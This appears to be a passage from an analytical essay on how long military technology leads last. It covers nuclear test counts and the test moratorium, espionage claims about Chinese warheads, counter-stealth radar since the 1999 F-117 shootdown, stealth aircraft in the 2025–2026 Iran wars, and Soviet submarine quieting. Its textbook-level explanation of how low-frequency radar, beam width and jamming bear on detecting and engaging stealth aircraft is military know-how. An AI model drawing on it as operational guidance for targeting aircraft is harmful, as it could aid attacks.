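The Hoover Institution gives the American, Soviet and Chinese counts below. The others come from the Arms Control Association's tally.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
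| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

Israel has never acknowledged a test. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, gives an American total of 1,054, which includes 24 joint tests with Britain.

These numbers show roughly how much evidence each country has for checking its codes, but they are a poor measure of warhead quality. China, for example, exploded a full hydrogen bomb on its sixth test. Britain has tested as often as China but has also had access to American weapon data since 1958.

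Tests also differ in how much weapon designers can learn from them. Some measured what an explosion did to military equipment, and more than 100 Soviet tests were for civilian projects such as digging reservoirs. Some tests set off several devices at once. Official catalogues list 1,149 American devices, including those in the joint tests, and 969 Soviet ones. The American lead over the Soviets is 47 percent counting tests but only 19 percent counting devices.

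The gap with China is far larger, at 23 tests to one, but designers probably learned less from later tests than from early ones. When scientists average repeated measurements, the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 23 times as many measurements make the average about five times as accurate. This is only a rough guide, because weapon tests are not repeated measurements of one thing, but it suggests that the American advantage in knowledge is well below 23 to one.

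### How the ranking froze

In June 1992 the Bush administration canceled all orders for new nuclear weapons. Congress then added a nine-month testing moratorium to a spending bill, which President Bush signed under election-year pressure. The last American test, Divider, had taken place shortly before and released as much energy as 5,000 tons of TNT, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Later presidents extended the moratorium.

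According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 10, 1996. China had held its last test six weeks earlier. The treaty has 187 signatures but has never taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The halt in testing therefore rests mostly on each government's own promise, and governments may define a test differently. The United States rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Russia and China have not said exactly what they count as a test.

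Without tests, the American laboratories had to vouch for aging weapons. During the Cold War the United States usually replaced a warhead after 15 to 20 years, and the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years, according to McNamara. Once replacement stopped, warheads grew older than any the designers had tested.

In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a program called stockpile stewardship to maintain American warheads without nuclear tests. Its scientists take warheads apart to look for signs of aging, simulate explosions on computers, and check the simulations against old test data. They also run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had run 34 of these by early 2026. The program costs about $25 billion a year.

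Stewardship seems to have worked so far. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no technical or military need to test. The laboratories' agreement is more convincing because many designers opposed a test ban in the 1980s. But outsiders cannot check the classified assessments, and the designers who learned their skills through testing are retiring.

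### What stolen designs and codes are worth

A rival that can't test might try to steal what it needs. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead that the Navy's Trident submarine missiles carry. The committee concluded that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own". It also warned that if China stole American test codes and data, it could use them on fast computers to reduce its need for tests.

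Part of the evidence was a Chinese document containing information about the W88 warhead, which a volunteer had given the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer, but why it did so remains unclear.

American intelligence agencies completed their own damage assessment a month before the Cox report came out. They agreed that espionage had probably sped up China's program, mainly by helping it avoid unpromising approaches. But they didn't know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they couldn't separate the effect of spying from the effects of published information and China's own research.

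Several scientists thought the committee had gone much too far. A Stanford group that included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and Michael May, a former director of Livermore, published a critique in December 1999. They found factual errors, unwarranted conclusions and inflammatory language. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, argued that no country would stockpile a weapon based on another country's computer codes.

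Agnew's point follows from how designers calibrate codes. They adjust the numbers in an American code to fit American devices, and a Chinese designer would need Chinese test results to find out whether those numbers also fit Chinese devices. A stolen design would also need testing, because a copy made in another country's factories differs slightly from the original, and a light warhead has little margin for such differences. The Soviets tested their bomb even though it was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

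Still, China could test until the summer of 1996. If it stole the W88 information before then, as the committee believed, it had time to test what it had learned. The same theft today would probably be worth less, because China could not openly test the result.

A rival that stole both the measurements from American tests and full descriptions of the devices could check its own codes against them. The moratorium prevents other countries from producing such data, but not from copying it. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied weapon codes onto portable tapes in the 1990s. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts but never with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. No public evidence shows that China received the tapes.

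### Trump's instruction and the accusations against China

On October 29, 2025, just before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programs. Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would cover the other parts of a weapon. President Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did.

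American officials then explained that "equal" referred to alleged Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. The State Department had been accusing Russia since 2019 of conducting tests with a tiny nuclear yield. On February 6, 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had exploded a nuclear device on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charge "outright lies".

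The public evidence is thin. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 that day. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said it matched an explosion of about ten tons, or a larger one if China had muffled it. Setting off a device in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling, reduces the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. Yeaw suggested that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more. If so, the explosion was about 200 to 400 tons, which would match DiNanno's claim. But this calculation assumes that the explosion was nuclear and that China muffled it.

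Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's monitoring organization, said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were too small for him to tell what had caused them. Yeaw said he had other information. He may be right, but outsiders can't confirm his claim because the government has not published that information.

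### Who would gain from new tests

Ten more tests would increase China's total by 22 percent and the American total by 1 percent, which is the basic reason to expect China to gain more if everyone resumed testing. Rusten argues that the United States and Russia have the most to lose, and that China is very unlikely to break the moratorium first. The Hoover Institution likewise expects renewed testing to erode the American advantage.

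China could probably make good use of new data. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Just the threat of US nuclear testing is bad enough* argues that China's computing power is at least equal to America's, so it mainly lacks measurements. Lewis, an expert the columnist consulted, thought China would "learn the most" from a general return to testing. The column describes Russia as rich in data but behind in computing, while Rusten considers Russian simulation about as strong as America's.

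How much a country would learn also depends on the size of its tests. In 2012 a National Research Council panel advising the US government estimated what a country could learn from tests of each size. The Hoover Institution summarizes the panel's findings.

| Size of test | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| Very small yield | Some benefit to Russia in maintaining or modernizing its weapons; limited value to the United States; no finding on China |
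| 1 to 100 tons | Any of the three countries could partly check its codes, modernize its arsenal and develop low-yield weapons |
| Several tests of multiple kilotons | Probably necessary before a country could field new kinds of strategic weapon outside its test experience |

The main reply is that China is already testing, so American restraint no longer protects the American lead. Schneider (2026) argues in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* that secret Russian and Chinese tests since the 1990s have had a considerable cumulative effect. He thinks tests with yields of hundreds of tons, combined with the designs in the Cox report, could let China field advanced warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. He also points out that in 1993 the Pentagon favored a treaty allowing tests of up to 500 tons because it thought such tests would help keep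 weapons safe and reliable.

If Schneider is right about the secret tests, the moratorium has not completely frozen the ranking. Open testing would still not be in the United States' interest. A country that has to hide its tests must keep them small, and Schneider acknowledges that tests with yields of hundreds of tons are worth less than high-yield ones. If the United States openly resumed testing, China could hold the larger tests that the panel thought necessary for new strategic weapons.

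If the United States needed tests to fix its own warheads, it might accept a gain for China in return. According to the Hoover Institution, no US official has made that argument. Officials have defended testing on grounds of equality with Russia and China. The United States could also pursue equality by getting all three countries to show that they are not testing. In 2023 the head of NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, proposed that the three countries bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments.

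### What had happened by late 2026

The United States could not have resumed underground tests quickly. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that it would need at least 36 months, so the earliest date would have been late October 2028 if work had begun the day after Trump's post. Kimball's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026) reports that an internal NNSA plan from February called for carrying out the president's instruction before the end of 2028. The government had still not said whether the instruction meant nuclear explosions.

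On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A few days earlier, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and compliance with the test ban. The two governments also discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China reportedly raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

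By early December, the United States, Russia and China had announced no nuclear explosions. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview published on November 16, Floyd said he was worried by governments willing to consider testing again. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were then practicing on-site inspections in Namibia. Inspectors could visit a suspected test site such as China's only once the treaty takes effect.

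## Counter-stealth sensing since the 1999 F-117 shootdown

A country can also end a rival's lead without copying its technology. From 1956 the American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union at heights that no Soviet fighter or missile could reach. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down with a new missile, and the overflights stopped.

In *The Price of Admission*, Major Josh Wiitala, a B-2 instructor pilot, writes that after the U-2, Soviet missile designers worked on countering the faster SR-71 and the low-flying F-111, and that designers had been working on countering stealth for at least the previous quarter century (Wiitala 2016). Fielding lags don't measure this progress, so the American lead in stealth bombers would still count as 29 years so far even if the B-2 could no longer get past a modern air defense.

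### The loss over Serbia

On March 27, 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war against Serbia, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 on its way back from a strike near Belgrade. The pilot ejected, and an American team rescued him several hours later. The missile was an SA-3, a Soviet type that had entered service 20 years before the F-117 first flew.

The battery had an old early-warning radar with a wavelength of about two meters, which showed the crew roughly where the aircraft was. A separate fire-control radar then had to locate the F-117 precisely enough to guide a missile. Zoltán Dani, the battery's commander, later said he never left this second radar on for more than about 20 seconds at a time and moved his equipment constantly, because American aircraft carried missiles that home in on radar signals. By the usual account, the fire-control radar locked on at about 13 kilometers, and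 the crew fired two missiles.

Most American accounts treat the loss as an operational failure. F-117s had flown similar routes on earlier nights, so a Serbian crew could guess where to wait. Jamming aircraft were too far away to help, and the fighters that attacked enemy radars were not covering the F-117 when the missiles came. Secrecy may have contributed to the poor coordination. War on the Rocks' *Computing the Value of Stealth*, by two Air Force majors, describes how classification kept the F-117 and B-2 apart from the rest of the Air Force, so other crews had to develop their tactics separately.

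Chinese military writers have more often taken the shootdown as proof that a modest air defense can beat stealth. By about 2000, the Chinese military had turned this lesson into a training goal. Under its "three attacks and three defenses" program, it told troops to practice attacking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and armed helicopters.

The rest of the war fits the American reading better. Serbia shot down no more stealth aircraft in the remaining ten weeks, although a missile reportedly damaged a second F-117. If it had found a dependable way to beat stealth, it should have shot down more. Serbian defenses shot down only one other crewed NATO aircraft, a non-stealthy F-16, which is also credited to Dani's battery. This suggests that his crew's skill mattered at least as much as any weakness specific to stealth.

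But the Chinese reading is not wrong. A 1960s missile could shoot down an F-117 when mission planners were careless, and protecting the plane better meant sending other aircraft with it. China evidently still saw value in stealth, since it went on to build hundreds of stealth fighters.

### How low-frequency radar works against stealth

A radar wave much shorter than a wing or tail fin bounces off it roughly as light bounces off a mirror, so designers can choose where the echo goes. Fire-control radars mostly use waves a few centimeters long. A wave about as long as the fin instead drives electric currents back and forth along the whole fin, and those currents send energy out in many directions, whatever the angle of the surface.

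Coatings also work less well at low frequencies. A simple absorbing layer works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is less than a centimeter for a 3-centimeter wave but half a meter for a 2-meter wave. Materials that slow the wave down allow a thinner layer, but it would probably still be too heavy for a fighter. Long-wavelength radar should be less effective against the B-2 than against fighters, because the B-2 is much larger and has no tail fins.

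Suppose an aircraft's radar cross-section is 0.001 square meters at a fire-control radar's frequency and 0.1 square meters, 100 times larger, at a low frequency. By the fourth-root rule, detection range is about 3.2 times longer at the low frequency, other things equal. For the radar in the Air Force Academy's example, range would increase from 84 kilometers to 265. If the aircraft flies at 900 kilometers an hour, warning time would increase from under six minutes to almost 18.

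In practice, the two kinds of radar usually also differ in power, antenna and background noise, but the example shows why air defenses keep such old-fashioned radars. Stealth still has some value against them, because the same radar would detect an ordinary aircraft from much farther away.

### Why detection is not a hit

A missile crew needs to locate the aircraft precisely, and long-wavelength radars do this poorly. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The table compares two made-up but realistic radars.

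| | Low-frequency early-warning radar | Fire-control radar |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 2 m | 3 cm |
| Antenna width | 8 m | 2 m |
| Beam width | about 14° | about 0.9° |
| Width of the beam 100 km away | 25 km | 1.5 km |

Operators can estimate where in the beam the target is, but with a low-frequency radar, even an estimate accurate to a tenth of the beam's width can be off by up to 2.5 kilometers at that distance. An SA-3 has to explode within tens of meters of its target. Many older low-frequency radars also can't measure height. A wide beam also picks up more clutter, the echoes from hills, buildings and weather that can hide a weak target.

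The low-frequency radar shows where a fire-control radar should search, but the fire-control radar still has to detect the aircraft at a high frequency, where stealth shaping works well. If the fire-control radar can detect an ordinary aircraft at 80 kilometers, its range against a stealth aircraft that reflects 10,000 times less is 8 kilometers. A stealth aircraft flying straight over the battery at 900 kilometers an hour is then within range for about 64 seconds. If it passes 7 kilometers to one side, the crew has about 31 seconds, and if it passes 9 kilometers away, the radar never detects it.

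The Serbian battery's radar could cover only a small patch of sky, but the F-117s were vulnerable because they kept flying predictable routes through the same part of the country.

Jamming can shrink that patch further. A jammer has to drown out the aircraft's echo, so an echo 10,000 times weaker can be hidden at the same distance with 1/10,000 of the jamming power. Wiitala says stealth aircraft can often get through alone, but that against the most advanced air defenses the Air Force combines them with jammers, decoys and attacks on radars.

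Defenders can narrow the gap between detecting a stealth aircraft and hitting it by using missiles with their own radar or heat seekers. Such a missile needs only rough directions for most of its flight because it can find the target itself at the end. The seeker must still detect the aircraft from wherever those directions bring the missile, and a radar seeker's small antenna limits its range.

### Infrared, passive and multi-site sensing

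A multi-site radar has receivers in several places, so one of them may catch an echo that an aircraft's stealth shaping has deflected away from the transmitter. Together, the receivers can also locate a target better than any one of them could alone. But the defender has to keep all the sites precisely synchronized and connected during an attack.

Passive radar transmits nothing. It detects the echoes of television and radio broadcasts, many of which use long waves. Missiles that home on radar signals therefore can't find it, but its operators don't control the broadcasts and can lose them if the stations go off the air.

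Infrared sensors detect heat from an aircraft's engines and from air friction on its skin. Designers can cool and hide the exhaust but can't eliminate the heat, and the sensors emit no radar signal that would warn the pilot. However, clouds and moisture block much of the infrared, and a single sensor measures direction but not distance. Infrared sensing works best at short range, for guiding a missile after the crew has roughly located the aircraft by other means.

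Matisek (2026), in *Stealth isn't Strategy*, argues that radars, satellites and optical and quantum sensors are forming a web that no aircraft can hide from. He expects the F-35 to become detectable and obsolete decades before its planned retirement in 2070. Some of this is speculative. There is no public evidence that anyone has used a quantum sensor to track a stealth aircraft in combat, and a satellite photograph of a bomber is of little use unless it reaches a missile crew before the bomber moves on. But the existing parts of this web, such as networks of radars that share data, can make up for one another's weaknesses, and a low-frequency radar and an infrared sensor are much more useful together than either is alone.

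### Chinese and Russian counter-stealth radars

China has invested in low-frequency radars for years. It showed two, the JY-27A and the YLC-8B, at the 2016 Zhuhai airshow, according to EurAsian Times. The JY-27A uses VHF waves, which are a meter or more long. The YLC-8B uses shorter UHF waves, which produce a sharper beam but are less effective against stealth shaping.

In May 2025 the state-owned company CETC displayed the JY-27A's successor, the JY-27V, whose antenna folds up for transport. CETC says the new radar has a bigger antenna, a lower frequency and better software. The bigger antenna would narrow the beam, but the lower frequency would widen it, so it is hard to tell from this description whether the JY-27V locates targets any better.

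The best public assessment is the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Air Defense Radar Industrial Base*, which draws on Chinese-language sources, satellite images and business databases. It found that Chinese industry makes radars for all heights and ranges, and that the newest appear to be among the most advanced in the world. Most radars in Chinese service belong to what it calls the third generation, which measures a target's height as well as its direction and distance, removing one weakness of the old early-warning radars.

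The institute belongs to the US Air Force, which has a stake in the finding because strong Chinese radars help justify buying newer stealth aircraft. The finding is still plausible, given the size of China's electronics industry. But it concerns the radars' general quality and doesn't show that they can guide a missile to an F-35.

Russia's best-known systems are the Nebo-M and the Rezonans-NE. SOFX's *China Unveils New Radar Capable of Detecting US F-22 and F-35 Jets* reports that the Nebo-M can detect the F-35 and that the Rezonans-NE can track both the F-35 and the B-2. Such claims mean very little without a detection range, since any radar can detect any stealth aircraft that comes close enough.

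One of the Chinese radars may have had its first real test in Iran. Four days before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, Defensemirror.com's *China Provides Stealth Aircraft Hunting Radar, BeiDou Satellite Link to Iran* (2026) relayed reports that China had delivered a YLC-8B, possibly as part of a program that included up to 16 transport flights in 56 hours. Nobody has confirmed the delivery, and no public evidence shows whether such a radar was working when the war began or detected anything.

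### Stealth aircraft in combat in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 seven B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites and returned safely. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said afterward that Iran's air-defense missile systems did not appear to have detected them. Israel had spent more than a week attacking those defenses, so the raid shows what stealth can do against a damaged air defense but is little evidence of how it would fare against an intact one. Iran also claimed to have shot down Israeli F-35s that month. Israel denied it, and Iran never produced convincing wreckage.

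The 2026 war was a longer test, and this time a stealth aircraft was hit. *US F-35 damaged by suspected Iranian fire makes emergency landing, sources say* (Britzky and Liebermann, CNN, March 19) reported that an F-35 had landed at an American base in the Middle East after what two sources believed was Iranian fire. Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, confirmed only that the aircraft had made an emergency landing after flying a combat mission over Iran, and that the incident was under investigation. Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in April that a missile had caused significant damage, that the landing was hard, and that the pilot had needed stitches for shrapnel wounds.

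The Pentagon officially confirmed the damage six months later, on September 14, when it published the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026). The report attributed the damage to "enemy fire" but did not name Iran, according to 林 (2026), in *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損*. Iranian state media presented this as an admission that Iran had hit the jet, in Press TV's *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026). The fire probably did come from Iran, since no other enemy is likely to have been shooting at American aircraft there.

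The weapon is still unconfirmed. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* described an unverified video that seemed to show the hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF F-35 Lands After Taking Fire Over Iran; Pilot Stable* pointed out that infrared sensors home in on heat, so an aircraft that evades radar may not evade them. Matisek states as fact that the weapon was a "358", a cheap Iranian missile that loiters in the air and finds its target optically, and that the same type shot down an F-15E and 24 MQ-9 drones. If he is right, Iran damaged the F-35 with a missile guided by a kind of sensor that radar stealth was never meant to defeat, so the hit is weak evidence about low-frequency radar.

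The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged since the war began, of which 49 are drones and 32 are crewed. The F-35 is the only stealthy crewed aircraft on the list, and it is listed as damaged, not destroyed. The list relies on news reports and official statements, so it could be missing damage that the Pentagon has kept quiet, as it did with the F-35 for half a year.

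Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the Washington Examiner that Iran had shot down only two crewed combat aircraft over its territory, an F-15E and an A-10, neither of which is stealthy (*Air Force's 'NASCAR pit crews' forced into overdrive by Iran war*). Air Force officials also praised the F-35's performance in the war, though they were unlikely to criticize it (Ceder 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). The losses favor stealth, but nobody has published how many missions each type flew over defended parts of Iran. An A-10 also flies low and slowly, so it would be easier to hit even if its radar echo were tiny.

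The F-117 lost in 1999 remains the only crewed stealth aircraft publicly known to have been shot down by an enemy. That record comes from wars against Iraq, Serbia, Iran and other countries much weaker than the United States. No stealth aircraft has faced an intact Chinese air defense, with its newest radars, long-range missiles and fighters working together, so the record is a poor guide to how an F-35 or B-2 would do near Taiwan.

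Wiitala's main argument, which doesn't depend on that record, is that a defense good enough to threaten stealth aircraft will threaten ordinary ones even more. This is probably true of radar, as the Academy's example shows, but if a defense can shoot down both kinds, a military may prefer to buy cheap aircraft that it can afford to lose. The Air Force plans to buy 100 B-21 bombers and 185 F-47 fighters, the successors to the B-2 and F-22. According to Matisek, the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, wants 200 B-21s and 300 F-47s. He would put more of the money into cheap drones and missiles that the United States can replace quickly.

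## Whether rivals could not copy or chose not to compete

The Soviet Union responded to American air power with radars and missiles and never fielded a stealth aircraft. It may have been unable to build one, or it may have seen little need to. The length of a lead doesn't show which, because a rival that matches a weapon after 20 years may have spent all 20 struggling to develop it, or ignored it for 15 and then developed it in five.

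### Splitting the lag into two parts

The fielding lag is the sum of two differences:

fielding lag = (rival's start date − leader's start date) + (rival's development time − leader's development time)

Development time runs from the start date to the first operational unit. Suppose the leader starts in year 0 and fields its weapon in year 8, while the rival starts in year 15 and fields its own in year 20. The lag is 12 years, because the rival started 15 years later but took three fewer years to develop its weapon.

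Start dates are often vague. EurAsian Times traces the J-20 to J-XX, a Chinese effort of the late 1990s to develop a stealth fighter, and reports that the air force chose the Chengdu company's design in 2008. The American stealth program began in 1974, and Lockheed won the contract for the program's first prototype in 1976. The US Air Force began planning the F-22 in 1981 and chose Lockheed's design in 1991. The table uses 1998 for the late 1990s and compares programs at the same stage, either their start or the choice of design.

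| Aircraft | Start dates compared | Later Chinese start | Difference in development time | Fielding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 and F-117 | Program begins, 1974 and 1998 | 24 years | 10 years slower | 34 years |
| J-20 and F-117 | Design chosen, 1976 and 2008 | 32 years | 2 years slower | 34 years |
| J-20 and F-22 | Program begins, 1981 and 1998 | 17 years | 5 years faster | 12 years |
| J-20 and F-22 | Design chosen, 1991 and 2008 | 17 years | 5 years faster | 12 years |

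China's late start explains most of its lag behind the F-117 and more than all of its lag behind the F-22, since the J-20 took less time to develop than the F-22. The F-22 comparison somewhat favors China, because the US Air Force was in less of a hurry after the Soviet Union collapsed and because it counts the J-20 as finished in 2017. If the standard is instead the mature J-20s of 2025, the lag is 20 years, because China started 17 years later and took three years longer.

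However, a country may start late because it can't start sooner. In 1981 China's air force flew mostly copies of Soviet fighters designed in the 1950s, and it could hardly have begun developing a rival to the F-22 that year even if its leaders had wanted one.

### When the Soviets started quieting their submarines

Russian histories give different dates for the start of the Soviet effort to quiet submarines. The earliest is June 4, 1965, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Soviet government ordered the first of a series of research programs called Zashchita ("Protection"). That date comes from *Снижение шумности отечественных атомных подводных лодок в период с 1965 по 1995*, a technical history by Пархоменко and Пархоменко (2012). In *Вклад предприятий судостроительной промышленности*, Денисов, Каверинский and Майзель (2012) put the practical start in the late 1960s and 1970s,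 when the navy ran detailed acoustic trials of its second-generation boats. The three work at Rubin, a design bureau that developed many of the missile submarines. The Krylov Institute, the shipbuilding industry's main research center, lists a package of acoustic stealth measures among its achievements of about 1975.

The US Navy ordered Thresher, its first submarine with machinery on a raft, in January 1958 and launched it in 1960. The Soviets launched the Akula 24 years later.

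| Soviet start | Later start | Slower development | Lag from Thresher to Akula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, first decree | 7 years | 17 years | 24 years |
| About 1969, acoustic trials | 11 years | 13 years | 24 years |
| About 1975, Krylov measures | 17 years | 7 years | 24 years |

The American start date is also debatable, since the Navy had studied noise before it ordered Thresher. For each year earlier that the American effort began, one more year of the Soviet lag would be due to a later start rather than slower development.

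The 1975 date is probably too late. The much quieter Victor III entered service in 1978, so its designers must have been working on noise before 1975. The Krylov entry more likely records a result of that work than its start. If either of the earlier dates is right, slow development accounts for more than half of the 24 years.

But the first program was small. Пархоменко and Пархоменко give the size of each one.

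| Program | Years | Projects | Ministries | Enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zashchita-1 | 1965–1968 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Zashchita-2 | 1969–1974 | 98 | 22 | 97 |
| Zashchita-3 | 1974–1979 | 110 | 25 | 111 |
| Zashchita-4 | 1980–1985 | 100 | 28 | 163 |
| Zashchita-5 | 1986–1990 | 60 | 28 | 170 |
| Zashchita-6 | 1991–1995 | 10 | 11 | 62 |

The second program had about four times as many projects as the first. The number of projects doesn't measure their budgets, but the increase suggests that quieting became a serious national effort around 1969. That year is a reasonable compromise between the dates of the decree and the trials. Using it as the starting point divides the lag almost evenly, with 11 years due to a later start and 13 to slower development.

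The 1965 decree shows that some Soviets cared about submarine noise, although the ocean engineer Ira Dyer, quoted in The National Interest, said that for a long time they "didn't seem to give a damn" about it. The decree came more than two years before John Walker began selling the US Navy's secrets, so his spying can't have started the Soviet quieting effort, though it may have helped it grow.

The programs eventually worked. Пархоменко and Пархоменко write that Soviet nuclear submarines became 30 times quieter in a little over 30 years. They measure noise by sound pressure, so a factor of 30 is about 30 decibels, which roughly matches Miasnikov's estimate of the improvement from the Hotel class to the Akula.

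### What the Soviet navy wanted more than quiet

*Red Perimeter Defeated* (Haas 2020), a reassessment of the naval contest in the Atlantic, argues that the Soviet navy's main concern was to protect the homeland from nuclear attack by sea. In the early 1960s the most pressing threat was American aircraft carriers, whose bombers could carry nuclear weapons. American planners instead expected the Soviets to attack the convoys that would supply Europe, as German U-boats had done in both world wars. Haas cites a 1978 CIA study that concluded the Soviets would use perhaps 10 percent of their attack submarines against shipping.

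The gap in start dates therefore existed partly because the Americans started early, to prepare for a submarine campaign that Moscow was not planning. This mistake gave them a head start in quieting and underwater listening. Haas also credits the US Navy with building on its first success with each new class of submarine, rather than settling for a modest advantage.

The Soviets gave high priority to attacking American carriers and built bombers, submarines and long-range missiles to do it. By Haas's account, America's advantage in defending its fleet from aircraft and missiles was much smaller than its advantage in hunting submarines. This is good evidence that Soviet priorities affected how far behind the Soviets were, although American priorities differed too. In the 1950s, American naval aviators cared more about nuclear strikes than about air defense.

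Soviet designers also sacrificed quietness for other goals. By the early 1970s, according to Пархоменко and Пархоменко, Soviet acoustics specialists knew that a quiet submarine needed a single hull, one propeller shaft, a slow-turning propeller, machinery that was not too powerful for its size, and plenty of room for vibration absorbers. They routinely recommended these features, yet the same history says Soviet submarines had none of them. That is an exaggeration, since the Victor had one propeller.

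The navy preferred double hulls because they gave some protection against weapons, collisions and grounding, and left space between the hulls for air bottles, communication buoys and sound-absorbing coatings. A second shaft added 5 or 6 decibels of noise. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, an extra 6 decibels doubles the range at which a given listener can hear a submarine.

The navy also wanted many submarines quickly, and in some years the Soviet Union built more than ten nuclear boats. According to the Rubin engineers, the navy asked for quieter second-generation boats but would not accept slower deliveries. For the third generation, it wanted noise cut to between a third and a half of the previous level, while keeping strict requirements for top speed and diving depth. The Americans had accepted lower speeds in exchange for quieter submarines.

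The Alfa, a submarine the Soviets built for speed, makes it hard to argue that their industry could not do difficult work with metal. CIA's *the ALFA SSN* recounts how one analyst became convinced that the Soviets were building the first submarine with a titanium hull, and then had to persuade the US Navy. Most Western analysts had thought that welding such a hull was impossible or far too expensive, according to Haas. The Alfa could reach 41 knots, fast enough to outrun some torpedoes of its day, but it was very loud at that speed. It was also unreliable, and the Soviets built only a handful.

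### How longer-range missiles reduced the need for quiet

From 1973 the Soviets could also protect their missile submarines by keeping them close to home. The older Yankee class carried missiles with a range of about 2,500 kilometers, so it had to cross the American listening barriers to get within range of the United States. The new Delta class carried the R-29 missile, which could fly 7,800 kilometers, so it could fire at American cities from Arctic waters near the Soviet coast, or even from its pier. In the mid-to-late 1970s the Soviet navy concentrated its forces around these waters, which Western analysts called bastions.

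A submarine that never has to pass a listening barrier has less need to be quiet. Cote estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the roughly 65 Soviet missile submarines stayed in port in peacetime, so their noise at sea hardly mattered. He also notes that the Soviet Union had always relied most on its land-based missiles. These points help explain why its missile submarines remained louder than its best attack submarines.

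Longer range did not fully replace quieting, though. Between 1974 and 1979, when the Deltas were already at sea, the Soviets ran 110 quieting projects, more than ever before. American attack submarines could follow the Deltas into the Arctic, and the Soviet attack submarines guarding them had to be quiet enough to fight back.

### What made quieting slow

Designers of the first two generations of Soviet nuclear submarines had almost no systematic knowledge of how the boats made noise, according to *Торжественное собрание ученых Российской академии наук* (Алфёров, Лавёров, Саркисов and colleagues, 2012), an account by Russian scientists and engineers. The designers did not know in any detail how vibration reached the hull or how the hull passed it into the water. Part of this ignorance came from earlier Soviet choices, since the US Navy had learned such things by measuring and hunting its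 own submarines.

Even with that knowledge, designers had to make better mounts for the machinery. A mount works like a spring. The softer the spring, the lower its natural frequency, meaning the rate at which the machine would bounce on it if someone gave it a push. The mount blocks vibration only well above that frequency. In the simplest textbook model, without damping, the share of the vibrating force that gets through is

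1 / ((f / f₀)² − 1)

where f is the frequency of the vibration and f₀ is the mount's natural frequency. According to Пархоменко and Пархоменко, the first Soviet nuclear submarines had their main turbines fixed rigidly in place. The second generation put them on mounts with a natural frequency of 18 hertz, and the third on mounts of 4 hertz. For a machine vibrating at 50 hertz, the 18-hertz mount lets through about 15 percent of the force and the 4-hertz mount about 0.6 percent.

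Real mounts do worse than this because hulls flex and pipes carry vibration past the mounts. Softer mounts also let the machinery move more. At 2 hertz it can shift by about 60 millimeters, so the mounts need air or water systems to keep it level.

These figures may explain a disagreement about when the Soviets first used rafts. Haas dates them to the Victor II, which entered service from 1972, while Cote infers from American testimony that they came with the Victor III in 1978. If the earlier boats had rafts on stiff mounts, both could be nearly right, because the Soviets would have had the technique for several years before it made their submarines much quieter.

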